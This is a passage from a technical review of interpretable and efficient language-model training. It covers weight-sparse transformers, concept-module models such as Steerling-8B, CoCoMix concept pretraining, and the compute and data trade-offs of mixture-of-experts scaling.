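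Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful but larger circuits. Gao and colleagues confirmed their prediction about long lists in the full model. They concede, however, that their circuits fail a stricter test, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant node's value can be replaced with any value it takes on the training data. Drori's results concern the pruning method, so sparse models may still be easier to understand than dense ones. But the results make the 16-fold difference less certain until someone measures it with a more faithful method.

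Evidence that doesn't rely on pruning also favours sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines one weight at a time by setting it to zero, finding where the model's predictions change most, and having a language model write a rule for those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule counts only if it covers no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undoes no more than 25%.

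In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights had a short rule for when they matter that reliably passed tests on ten fresh samples of text. The figure was 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The sparse models had much higher rates, but most of their nonzero weights still have no short explanation. Because a rule describes only when a weight matters, a reader may still not know what the weight computes. The method may also miss some explanations because its rules can't easily express meaning or conditions that depend on distant text.

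### Attempts to reduce the cost

Drori's software trains sparse models about three times as fast as the code that OpenAI released. Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026), in *Beyond Masked Sparsity*, go further by storing and processing only the nonzero weights. With 90% of the weights at zero, a single layer trained 3.7 times as fast as a dense layer of the same size, although ideally it would need only a tenth of the arithmetic. These tests used small batches, and other sparse software can be faster on larger ones. In a version of GPT-2 with 99% of its weights at zero, the method used up to 40% less peak memory during training than software that stores the zeros.

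Badour and colleagues also avoid the dense third multiplication by computing changes only for connections that already exist. Their software therefore needs a separate rule for adding connections, while the OpenAI method compares all possible connections at every step. It isn't clear that a model trained with their software would learn equally good circuits.

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train leading models with their method. One of them, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to pretrain an interpretable model as a downside they accept for clean circuits. They would rather use sparse models to understand dense ones, so they train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type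 of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Bridges let developers keep the efficient model, but someone still has to train the sparse one. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting it to a narrow, important behaviour such as deception.

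In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a trained dense model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. They approximated each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two connects a few inputs to a few outputs, so a researcher can study or remove it separately. The team replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, then adjusted the remaining nonzero values.

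The sparse model converted from GPT-2 had a loss of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch on 2.88 billion. This 140-fold difference leaves out the text used to train GPT-2, so it doesn't show that sparse structure speeds up learning. Both models had only about 68% of their weights at zero. That may be too few to produce useful circuits, since on two of four tasks, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance or even improved it. Removing the converted model's circuits did hurt its performance on all four tasks, though Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each unit has a single meaning.

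Developers can also leave the weights dense and limit which neurons are active. *Sparse Transformer (2026)* does this in a language model's feedforward layers and reports neurons that mostly respond to one concept each. Its measurements suggest that a moderate increase in width can make up for the performance lost to extreme activation sparsity. Gao and colleagues propose combining sparse weights with mixture-of-experts routing, a more computationally efficient kind of sparsity because hardware can skip a whole expert at once.

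## Language models pretrained with concept targets

A developer can also leave a language model's weights dense and train it to predict concepts as well as text. The main obstacle is getting the labels. Radiologists had already rated the knees in Koh and colleagues' experiments, but nobody had labeled a trillion tokens of text with the concepts in each passage. Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, used language models to write concepts with readable names and assign them to the text. It reports a small loss in performance. Researchers at Meta took unnamed concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on a small language model. They report needing about a fifth fewer training tokens, though their method probably needs more compute in total.

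### Labels for a trillion tokens

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in its result. In June 2026 it launched Clarity, a product that runs on the company's own model, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* reports that it raised $9 million in seed funding. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, is also an author of the scaling study. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse-engineering finished models has failed to produce systems that people can reliably steer, and the company wants to build such systems.

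To build their list of concepts, Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags. The team grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. They then dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts, each with a name and a one-sentence description written by the Mistral model. An annotator model with 0.6 billion parameters then assigned concepts to the whole corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

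The names seem reasonable. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw the words most typical of a concept and rated how well various names fitted them. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The assignments are noisier. A language model judge rated the relevance of the annotator's choices at 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived from the original tags.

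The study's compute budgets leave out all of this labelling. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the annotator used roughly 2 × 0.6 billion × 1.5 trillion = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If the Mistral model read and wrote 500 tokens per chunk, the tagging added about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The total is around 4% of the compute used to train the company's 8-billion-parameter model. Annotating a token takes more compute than training a plain 85-million-parameter model on it, so the labelling would be a large overhead for a single small model. But the labels can be reused for every later model trained on the same text.

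### The concept module

The module sits between the main network and the final layer, which turns an internal state into a score for every possible token. The internal state at one position, h, is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8B model. One small network estimates from h how strongly each labelled concept is present. Another does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. Each concept has a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. The vector k is the sum of the labelled concepts' directions, each multiplied by its strength, and u is the same sum for the learned concepts. A leftover channel, e = h − k − u, holds the rest of h.

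The final layer is linear, so a token's score is also a sum of three parts:

score = w·k + w·u + w·e,

where w is the list of weights that the final layer uses for that token. Suppose the score for "goal" is 9, with 5 coming from labelled concepts such as football, 3 from learned concepts and 1 from the leftover channel. A reader can look up how much football contributed and subtract exactly that amount.

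This split is exact for any k and u, even random ones, because the leftover channel always makes up the difference. Exactness therefore doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones, or how the layers below arrived at the concept strengths. Those layers are as opaque as in any other transformer, and Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim to make the entire model understandable.

Training determines what the concepts mean. The loss has terms for predicting the text, detecting the labelled concepts, making the learned concepts account for what the labelled ones miss, and keeping the two sets independent. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model only has to detect the concept somewhere in it. If p is the predicted probability at one token, the probability for the chunk is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over its tokens. For example, three tokens at 50% each give 87.5%. For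 much of training, the module receives the true labels in place of its own predictions about half the time, which keeps the text-prediction loss from making the labelled concepts encode something else.

The module uses about 135,000 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. They can't all be at right angles, so they must overlap. Madsen and colleagues write that the module sidesteps superposition because each concept has its own direction, but this overlap is superposition in the usual sense. The improvement is that a reader knows in advance which directions the labelled concepts use. The network can still pack many features into a small space, which may be why the module hinders learning much less than weight sparsity does.

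### Four families at matched compute

The study compares two kinds of language model, each with and without the module. An autoregressive model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The company's diffusion model hides random tokens and learns to fill them in, working through the text in blocks of 64. The main networks have 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each model family, Madsen and colleagues trained four to six sizes at each of four compute budgets. They fitted a curve to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best loss. All the runs used the same data and optimiser.

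The compute budgets include the module's own computation, so a concept model trains on fewer tokens than a plain model with the same main network and budget. The difference is very large at small sizes because the concept list doesn't shrink with the model. This comparison comes from putting the model dimensions into the paper's compute formula.

| Parameters in the main network | Extra compute per token with the module |
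|---|---|
| 10 million | 191% |
| 85 million | 52% |
| 400 million | 19% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% |
| 8 billion | 3% |

The compute budgets listed in the paper run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. No single family spans more than a factor of 31.

Madsen and colleagues summarise each family with a few fitted numbers. The best loss at a compute budget C is roughly proportional to C raised to a small negative power, and the best model size and number of training tokens are proportional to C raised to positive powers. The first three numeric columns give these exponents. The last column gives the loss, in nats, that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A loss of L nats means that the model gives the right token a typical probability of e⁻ᴸ. Brackets show 90% intervals.

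| Family | Model size | Tokens | Loss | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 0.445 (0.409 to 0.559) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 0.524 (0.412 to 0.632) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 0.481 (0.370 to 0.643) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
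| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | 0.374 (0.204 to 0.548) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The 0.686 comes from the text of an appendix, where a table has 0.503 instead.

### Is the cost small and fixed?

In Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the concept models improved faster with compute than the plain models over the measured range. With ten times the compute, the autoregressive models' loss falls by 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For the diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. The paper calls interpretability a "fixed tax", and in the web version of the study, Madsen and colleagues say the concept models' loss lines run parallel to the plain models'. Parallel lines would need equal loss exponents, but in both pairs the exponents differ by more than their intervals allow.

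The paper has a good explanation for the steeper line. The smallest concept models have a concept list far too large for their size, which raises their loss and makes the line look steeper than it would be for larger models. The same problem distorts the loss floors. Taken literally, they imply that adding the module lowers the best achievable loss by about 0.7 nats, a very large improvement that the paper doesn't claim. The intervals on the concept models' floors are also more than a nat wide.

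The evidence doesn't point to a penalty that grows with scale, which was the more worrying possibility. The "small, fixed offset" in the paper refers to the exponents, which set how fast loss falls as compute grows. Even a fixed difference between exponents therefore has a growing effect on loss. If the difference were real, it would increasingly favour the concept models.

The difference in loss at equal compute is the more useful number. Madsen and colleagues plot the best losses for all four families, and each pair shares two budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but the paper shows the difference only as a distance between plotted points. Judging that distance by eye can mislead, because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small gap can take a lot of compute to close. With the plain autoregressive exponent of −0.060, a model whose loss is 1% too high needs about 18% more compute to catch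 up, and one whose loss is 5% too high needs about 2.3 times as much.

Closing a fixed gap in nats also takes a larger percentage increase in compute as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the module adds 0.05 nats of loss at every scale. Under the same exponent, reducing the loss from 3.50 to 3.45 takes about 27% more compute, while reducing it from 2.50 to 2.45 takes about 40% more.

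### The 8B model

Guide Labs trained one large model, Steerling-8B, on 1.35 trillion tokens with 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs. It is a diffusion model with the concept module. The company didn't train an 8B version without the module, so there is no direct comparison at that size.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether they could predict the large model's loss from the small ones. Their preferred curve, which includes a loss floor, predicted 2.61 nats, and a plain power law predicted 2.25. The model reached 2.72. The preferred curve missed by 0.11 nats, and near the end of either curve, reducing loss by that much takes roughly two to three times the compute. Some of the miss may have nothing to do with concepts, since the large model trained on a different mix of text with a different schedule for hiding tokens. Predicting a concept model from smaller concept models shows that their loss changes regularly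 with scale, but not how much better a plain model would have done.

The comparison with other companies' models has a similar limit. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. The paper bases its claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on those averages. Steerling-8B beat Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap widened after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, and the five other models averaged 45.4%.

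The team traced several of the model's weaknesses to ordinary mistakes rather than to the module. The corpus had little mathematics or code, and late in pretraining the schedule hid so many tokens that the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Training on a further 150 billion tokens with a better mixture and schedule raised MMLU from 29.8% to 46.4% and a test of school mathematics from 14.0% to 44.4%. These mistakes, together with the differences in compute and data, could easily hide a loss of several points caused by the module, or make a negligible loss look large.

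### Do the concepts become clearer with scale?

Madsen and colleagues followed four legibility scores across the same training runs, and all four improved with compute. Compute alone gives a modest fit, explaining between half and three quarters of the variation between checkpoints, while treating parameters and tokens separately explains 62% to 94%. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* points out that the best way to divide compute between model size and training data is not the same for every score. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping labelled and learned concepts separate, while more training data did more to align a concept's direction with its name.

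The concept-detection loss of 0.002 at 8B is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well. The loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts, and in a test on held-out text the annotator assigned only about eight per chunk. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also score about 0.002.

The alignment score is more informative. For each concept in a sample, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name matched the tokens that its direction promotes most. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77, close to the 3.87 predicted from small models. The results for independence between labelled and learned concepts are less clear. The 8B model scored 1.55, where lower is better. This was better than the 2.16 predicted by the compute-only fit but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by the fit that treats parameters and tokens separately. Instruction tuning then raised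 the score to 2.86.

The fourth score, the share of the output that comes from concepts rather than the leftover channel, was 88% at 8B. This includes both labelled and learned concepts, so a prediction could come entirely from learned concepts that nobody has named and still count as fully explained.

A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match concept labels might make it look interpretable without giving the named concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have some effect, because the module lies on the path to the output and removing a concept's contribution changes the scores. But the rest of the network need not use the concept in its own computations, and the company's first steering tests suggest that it often didn't. When researchers added a concept's direction to the internal states of a late pretraining checkpoint, the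 module failed to register about a third of the concepts tested, however strongly the researchers added them.

Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such edits. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. In a separate trial at 10 billion tokens, adding this steering training left benchmark results almost unchanged. Another small trial removed the true concept labels from the module's input as pretraining went on. The alignment score stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7, but the model predicted text just as well. In this design, the accuracy of the concept names can apparently vary widely with little effect on performance.

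### The leftover channel

Madsen and colleagues kept the leftover channel after testing a model without it, in which every prediction had to go through the concepts. The model's main network had 1.5 billion parameters. Without the channel, the loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the channel. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

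This is probably the study's closest measurement of how much strict legibility hurts performance, and the loss isn't small. Even the version without a leftover channel had about 100,000 unnamed learned concepts. The result resembles the fall in accuracy when researchers closed off leakage in image bottlenecks. The loss was low in the scaling study, but its model could send whatever the concepts missed through another route.

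Compression may instead explain some of the damage from removing the leftover channel. To save parameters, the team restricted the learned concepts' directions to a 256-dimensional space, while the internal state had 2,304 dimensions. A version without this restriction depended less on the leftover channel: about 90% of its output came from concepts, compared with 80%. Removing the channel might have harmed that version less, but the team didn't test this.

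### Concepts from a smaller model

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMix, a method from Meta that uses concepts without naming them. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder that splits the internal state of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 into 32,768 features. At each position in the training text, CoCoMix scores every feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the next-token prediction loss. This product estimates how much the feature affected the loss. The four features with the highest scores become the concept targets for that position.

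A new model then trains on the same text. It predicts the four targets from its internal state at an intermediate layer, which is a quarter of the way through the network in the two larger models. It compresses its strongest predictions into a single vector and inserts that vector into the sequence after the token it came from. The sequence h₁ h₂ h₃ becomes h₁ c₁ h₂ c₂ h₃ c₃, and the remaining layers process all six positions. The training loss is the usual next-token loss plus 0.1 times the error on the concept targets.

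Tack and colleagues compared this with plain training and with knowledge distillation, which trains the new model to imitate GPT-2's next-token probabilities. The table gives perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, after 20 billion tokens, with average accuracy on five reasoning tasks in brackets. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.

| Model size | Plain training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
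|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 25.3 (42.7%) | 25.2 (42.8%) | 24.7 (42.9%) |
| 386 million | 16.3 (46.8%) | 16.4 (47.0%) | 15.9 (47.5%) |
| 1.38 billion | 14.3 (48.7%) | 14.2 (49.1%) | 13.9 (49.7%) |

CoCoMix's gains are small but consistent, and they continue when the new model is ten times the size of GPT-2. Distillation does less well at that size, presumably because a strong student gains little by copying a weak teacher's predictions. When the models were trained on mathematical web pages, which are unlike GPT-2's training text, distillation eventually fell behind plain training, but CoCoMix still helped. One of the larger gains was at 386 million parameters, where average perplexity over three text collections fell from 24.2 to 21.4, but most of that drop came from a single collection, LAMBADA.

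The main result comes from a longer run of 200 billion tokens. Trained with a tool that researchers developed for interpreting models, the 1.38-billion-parameter CoCoMix model matched the plain model's perplexity with about 43 billion fewer tokens, a reduction of 21.5%.

The tokens that CoCoMix saved may have been repeats, however. The usual public version of OpenWebText contains around 9 billion tokens, so if Tack and colleagues used it, the long run went over the same text more than 20 times. CoCoMix would then have saved several passes over text the model had already seen. That would be a weaker result for a developer who is short of data, since new text normally helps much more than a twentieth repetition. It also would not show how much CoCoMix saves on text that the model sees only once.

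### The break-even point

A saving of 21.5% in tokens lowers total compute only if the overhead per token is below about 27%, since 1/0.785 = 1.27.

The paper says that CoCoMix uses more FLOPs than plain training but doesn't say how many. The architecture allows an estimate. In the 1.38-billion-parameter model, the first 6 of 24 layers process the normal sequence, and the other 18 process a sequence twice as long. Counting only the layers, CoCoMix uses (6 + 2 × 18)/24 = 1.75 times as much compute per token as an ordinary model with the same layers. The true ratio should be a little lower, perhaps 1.6 or 1.7, because the plain model has slightly wider layers and both models do some arithmetic outside the layers.

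| Compute per token, relative to plain training | Total compute for equal perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 1.60 | 1.26 |
| 1.75 | 1.37 |

By this estimate, CoCoMix needs 26% to 37% more compute than plain training to reach the same perplexity. Running GPT-2 over the training text to produce the targets would add perhaps 5% at this size, and a much larger percentage for the 69-million-parameter model, which is smaller than GPT-2. A developer could store the targets and reuse them, as with the Guide Labs labels.

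Tack and colleagues matched the plain models to CoCoMix on active parameters but not on compute. A fairer test of compute efficiency would match compute by giving the plain models extra layers or more training. Their perplexity might then fall below CoCoMix's.

The researchers also tried a variant that uses less compute per token and might do better on total compute. It adds the concept vector to the token's existing internal state, which leaves the sequence at its normal length. This beat plain training, though by less than inserting the vector did. The extra compute would come mostly from the layer that predicts the concepts, and would likely be under 10% per token at this model size. At 10%, the variant would save compute if it cut tokens by more than about 9%, but the paper gives a token saving only for the version that inserts the vector.

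### Where the token saving comes from

The model with concepts did better than one with pause tokens, which are learned vectors with no concept information, inserted at the same layer and in the same number. Tack and colleagues made this comparison because doubling the sequence length lets the network do more computation, which might help regardless of the concepts. Inserting concept vectors without training the model to predict the targets had little effect. Training it to predict the targets without inserting anything helped a little, and doing both helped most. All of these tests used the smallest model and 20 billion tokens.

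Performance got worse when the new model had to predict GPT-2's whole internal state instead of the features that the sparse autoencoder found in it. The researchers suspect that the full state contains a lot of noise. Choosing features by their influence on the next token, rather than by how active they were, improved sample efficiency by 17.5%. These results are the best signs that splitting knowledge into separate parts can help a language model learn, although the features came from an already trained model.

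The evidence that CoCoMix is more legible is much weaker. The researchers strengthened individual features in CoCoMix and GPT-2 and compared the resulting text. Strengthening a feature connected with web addresses made both models produce web addresses. They give several such examples but report no score for how well people can understand or predict the model. The ordinary internal states also continue through every layer alongside the concept vectors, so the model can ignore a concept. In the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8% of the features had almost no weight in the inserted vector.

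### Named concepts and useful concepts

| | Steerling-8B | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the concepts | Tags written by a language model | Features found in GPT-2 |
| Readable names | 33,732 concepts | None supplied |
| Where they enter | Just before the output | Early layers |
| Extra compute per token | About 3% at 8B | Roughly 60% to 75% at 1.38B |
| Effect on learning | No token saving reported | 21.5% fewer tokens for equal perplexity |

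The projects differ in too many ways for the table to show that readable names are the reason Steerling-8B had no token saving. A Guide Labs label marks a topic somewhere in a chunk of 150 tokens or more, and most topics give little information about which word comes next. CoCoMix picks its targets at each position by their influence on the next token. It also feeds the model's predictions of those targets back into the network early enough for later layers to use them, while in the Guide Labs module only the final linear layer can use the concepts.

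As with the knee and bird models, the information in the labels is likely to matter most. One could test this by scoring Guide Labs' named concepts the way CoCoMix scores its features, training on the few that most affect each next token, and adding them to the internal state in an early layer. Guide Labs already has some finer labels from its steering training, for which it tagged about 400 million tokens individually with the concepts they express, whereas 1.5 trillion tokens have labels only for whole chunks.

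## Mixture-of-experts training: compute saved and data needed

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) routing reduces the compute that a language model needs, often severalfold, whereas weight sparsity and concept modules increase it. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, attribute the design's popularity to efficient scaling and deployment and don't list legibility as a reason. Routing clearly speeds up learning per unit of compute, but whether it also reduces the number of distinct tokens a model needs depends on how often the training text repeats and how the developer handles overfitting.

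### Two parameter counts

In a transformer, an MoE layer replaces the feedforward part, which processes each position separately, with N experts, usually smaller feedforward networks. The layer's output is y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where x is the token's internal state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is that expert's weight. To set the weights, a router multiplies x by a matrix and converts the results into scores that add up to 1. It then keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If four experts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and K is 2, the output is 0.5E₁(x) + 0.3E₂(x), and the other two experts don't have to be run.

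Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, give approximate parameter counts, leaving out the vocabulary table:

total = ld²(4 + 3N/g)
active = ld²(4 + 3K/g)

Here l is the number of layers, d is the width of the internal state, and each expert has width d/g. One of their models has 18 layers, a width of 1,024, and 128 experts per layer, each a quarter of that width, with eight active at a time. The formulas give 1.9 billion total parameters and 189 million active ones. Doubling the number of experts to 256 would raise the total to 3.7 billion but leave the active count unchanged, because N appears only in the first formula. Compute per token would barely change, but the hardware would need memory for the extra weights.

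Li, Rothermel and colleagues note in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) that routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts unless something corrects this. Developers usually add a penalty of N Σ fᵢpᵢ to the loss, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the router's average score for that expert. With two experts and each token going to one of them, an even split gives 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, while sending every token to the same expert with a score of 1 gives 2. The penalty evens out the workload regardless of what the tokens are about, and the training objective doesn't directly reward an expert for specializing in something a person could name.

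### Efficiency leverage

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, measured the compute saving by training more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means the MoE model needs half as much compute.

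The team first looked for good learning rates and batch sizes at each compute budget, since MoE and dense models do best with different ones. They then varied one feature of the MoE at a time while holding compute per token fixed. They lowered the activation ratio by adding experts while keeping the number of active ones the same, until 0.8% of experts were active. The lowest ratio gave the lowest loss at every budget, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

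Expert size had an optimum. When the team split the same parameters into more and smaller experts, loss first fell and then rose again. The best experts had an inner width of roughly a sixth of the model's width. Leverage also grew with the compute budget. The fitted formula is

leverage = (A + 0.0163)ᵖ, with p = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.0167(log₂G)².

A is the activation ratio, C is the compute budget, and G is twice the model's width divided by the expert's width. Using base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for expert size reproduces the paper's prediction of a leverage just above 7 at 10²² FLOPs with 3.1% of experts active. The constant 0.0163 makes the benefit of lowering the activation ratio level off as the ratio approaches zero. The table gives the formula's results for G = 12.

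| Share of experts active | Leverage at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Leverage at 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 |

The last column extrapolates well beyond the budgets used for the fit. It also relies on leverage continuing to grow, which requires an MoE's loss to fall faster with compute than a dense model's. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes cases in which extra experts mainly change the scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. In those cases, leverage would stay roughly level as budgets grow.

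### A test on a trillion tokens

Tian and colleagues tested one of these predictions directly. Their MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion of them per token. Each MoE layer activates 12 of its 384 experts for each token, plus one that is always on. They trained it and a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model on the same trillion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese.

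The final training losses differed by about 0.01. The MoE averaged 45.5 on the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, but the MoE did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). The MoE used about a seventh as many active parameters as the dense model, and so about a seventh of the compute, as predicted.

Both models processed the same tokens, so the whole saving came from the MoE using less compute per token. The MoE was no more sample-efficient than the dense model. The dense model's loss fell faster early in training, and the MoE caught up only later.

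The factor of seven covers only arithmetic. It excludes the storage for Ling-mini-beta's weights, which are almost three times as numerous as the dense model's, and the communication between chips that routing adds. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) also points out that MoE training typically uses less of the hardware's capacity than dense training does. The saving in time or money would therefore usually be less than sevenfold.

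### Modules or extra capacity

An MoE differs from a dense model in having separate modules and more parameters. Li, Rothermel and colleagues separated the two effects as part of a study of over 2,000 training runs. They divided the feedforward part of a dense model into two, four or eight equal pieces and kept every piece active, so the number of parameters stayed the same. One version weighted the pieces equally, and another learned the weights. In both versions and at every model size, more pieces meant worse performance.

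Dividing the network into parts was therefore a small handicap in itself. The benefit came from the inactive parameters. Adding more kept reducing the loss, even when the experts held 128 times as many parameters in total as the model used for any one token. This test doesn't cover modules that match the structure of the task. Such modules greatly reduced the number of examples needed in Boopathy and colleagues' experiments.

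Liew and colleagues also found that the total parameter count matters most. Across models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens, the total count explained 93% of the variation in loss and the active count explained 64%. Their fitted law implies that doubling the total lowers loss by about 3.5%, and that halving the share of experts in use at the same total raises loss by about 1.3%.

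That helps explain why studies recommend such different activation ratios. Tian and colleagues fixed the compute per token and let total parameters grow, so a smaller active share always meant a bigger model. Li, Xuyang and colleagues fixed total parameters and training compute, and got the best results with about 20% of parameters active. Zhao and colleagues, who ran 446 experiments at Tencent, estimate that loss is lowest with 43% active in a 20-billion-parameter model and 20% in a trillion-parameter one. When they account for cost, the best range drops to 5% to 9%.

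The disagreement about expert size is harder to resolve. Li, Rothermel and colleagues recommend much larger experts than Tian and colleagues at Ant Group do, and suggest that the Ant Group study reached the wrong answer because it changed the size and number of experts together. But the best size in Li, Rothermel and colleagues' results shrank as models grew, so the two recommendations may be closer for large models.

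### When the dense model wins

The smallest models that Li, Rothermel and colleagues trained had about 10 million and 20 million active parameters. With the standard budget of roughly 20 tokens per active parameter, every MoE at these sizes did worse than the dense model. The team then trained the 10-million models on 4 billion tokens instead of 200 million (20 times as much data) and the 20-million models on 2 billion instead of 400 million (5 times as much), and the MoEs did better than the dense models.

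These parameter counts include the vocabulary table, which takes up nearly all of the 10-million model and leaves about 111,000 parameters for the layers where routing could make a difference. According to the paper, even badly configured MoEs often beat dense models on the standard budget from 50 million active parameters upwards. One of its tables seems to contradict this, because the MoE averaged a higher loss (5.70) than the dense model (5.38) in repeated runs at 50 million. The exact size at which MoEs overtake dense models is therefore uncertain, but Ling-mini-beta's slow start would make sense if a larger MoE needs some minimum amount of training before it pulls ahead.

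Tian and colleagues use this slow start to explain an older result. In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of MoE models over dense ones disappears beyond a certain size. They had trained models of all sizes on a fixed dataset, which may have left the large MoEs undertrained.

### More tokens for the same compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget can spend it on a larger model or on more training tokens. Tian and colleagues fitted the best number of tokens D for each design, using an MoE with four of 64 experts active plus one that is always on:

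dense: D = 15.26 × C^0.4578
MoE: D = 5.22 × C^0.4905

| Compute budget | Dense | MoE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 21.9 billion tokens | 33.7 billion tokens | 1.54 |
| 10²² FLOPs | 180 billion tokens | 323 billion tokens | 1.79 |

The second row is an extrapolation because the fit used only budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The ratio grows by about 16% for every hundredfold increase in compute.

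The MoE in each row reaches a lower loss than the dense model, so its higher token count doesn't show that MoEs are less sample-efficient. By the leverage formula, this MoE at 10²⁰ FLOPs should match a dense model trained with about 2.5 times as much compute. The optimal token count for that larger dense run is 33.4 billion, almost the same as the MoE's 33.7 billion. At 10²² FLOPs, the leverage is about 3.6, and the optimal token counts are 324 billion for the dense run and 323 billion for the MoE.

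This calculation is rough, partly because the leverage formula comes from models trained on more tokens than the compute optimum. But like the trillion-token test, it suggests that the two designs use about the same amount of fresh text at equal loss. An MoE needs more data when a developer uses the saved compute to reach a lower loss.

A developer who doesn't have that extra text can repeat what is available. With 180 billion distinct tokens, training the MoE at 10²² FLOPs would take about 1.8 passes. Dense models lose little over the first four passes, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites evidence that further passes keep helping them until about 16 and stop helping by 40. MoEs tolerate less repetition than dense models.

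### Repeating the text

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained dense and MoE models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. They fixed the total number of training tokens at about 20 per active parameter and reduced the number of distinct tokens by repeating text. The 80-million-parameter models, for example, always trained on 1.6 billion tokens. In one run these were all distinct, while in another the model made 32 passes over 50 million tokens. At each setting, the dense and MoE models used the same text and about the same compute.

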